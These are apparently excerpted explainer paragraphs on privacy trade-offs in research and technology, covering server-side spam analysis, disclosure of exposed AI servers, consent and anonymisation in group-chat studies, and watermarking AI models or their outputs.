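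But WhatsApp catches coordinated spam by comparing accounts with one another, which a single phone cannot do. A compromise would be to keep the analysis on the server but delete the names quickly and store counts rather than names, such as the number of strangers an account contacted that day. This would protect past contacts from a later thief or court order but leave less evidence for an appeal.

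A list of AI servers that are open to the internet could help their owners fix them or help an attacker find them. SentinelLABS published totals by country and type of network, which show the scale of the problem without identifying particular machines.

A group member who agrees to share a chat with a researcher also shares the other members' messages, and those members may never learn of it. Asking everyone for consent would be fairer, but in a group that shares hate speech it would probably end the study. Collecting messages from public groups is less objectionable because members know that strangers can join, though few expect a stranger to keep a permanent copy.

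Researchers can replace phone numbers with codes and remove names before anyone reads the messages. They can also exclude very small groups, as Liu and colleagues did. For a study of rumours, they could keep only messages that appear in several unrelated groups, which would leave out most personal conversation. That rule would make a study of harassment impossible, so the right safeguard depends on the research question.

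**A watermark can identify a model or a person.** If every copy of a model carries the same watermark, a match shows only which model probably wrote a text. A hosted provider could give each account its own watermark key and use it to identify the author of an anonymous post. Developers can also mark individual copies of a model, which could show which customer leaked a closed model. But if a developer marked each public download separately, the developer could connect a dissident's writing to the name they gave to get the file.

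Using one mark for all copies of a model avoids most of this danger. An independent body could hold the detection key and report only whether a text matches, so the developer would not learn who asked about which text. Investigators should still treat a match only as a lead, because someone may have forged the mark or copied the model from the person who first downloaded it.
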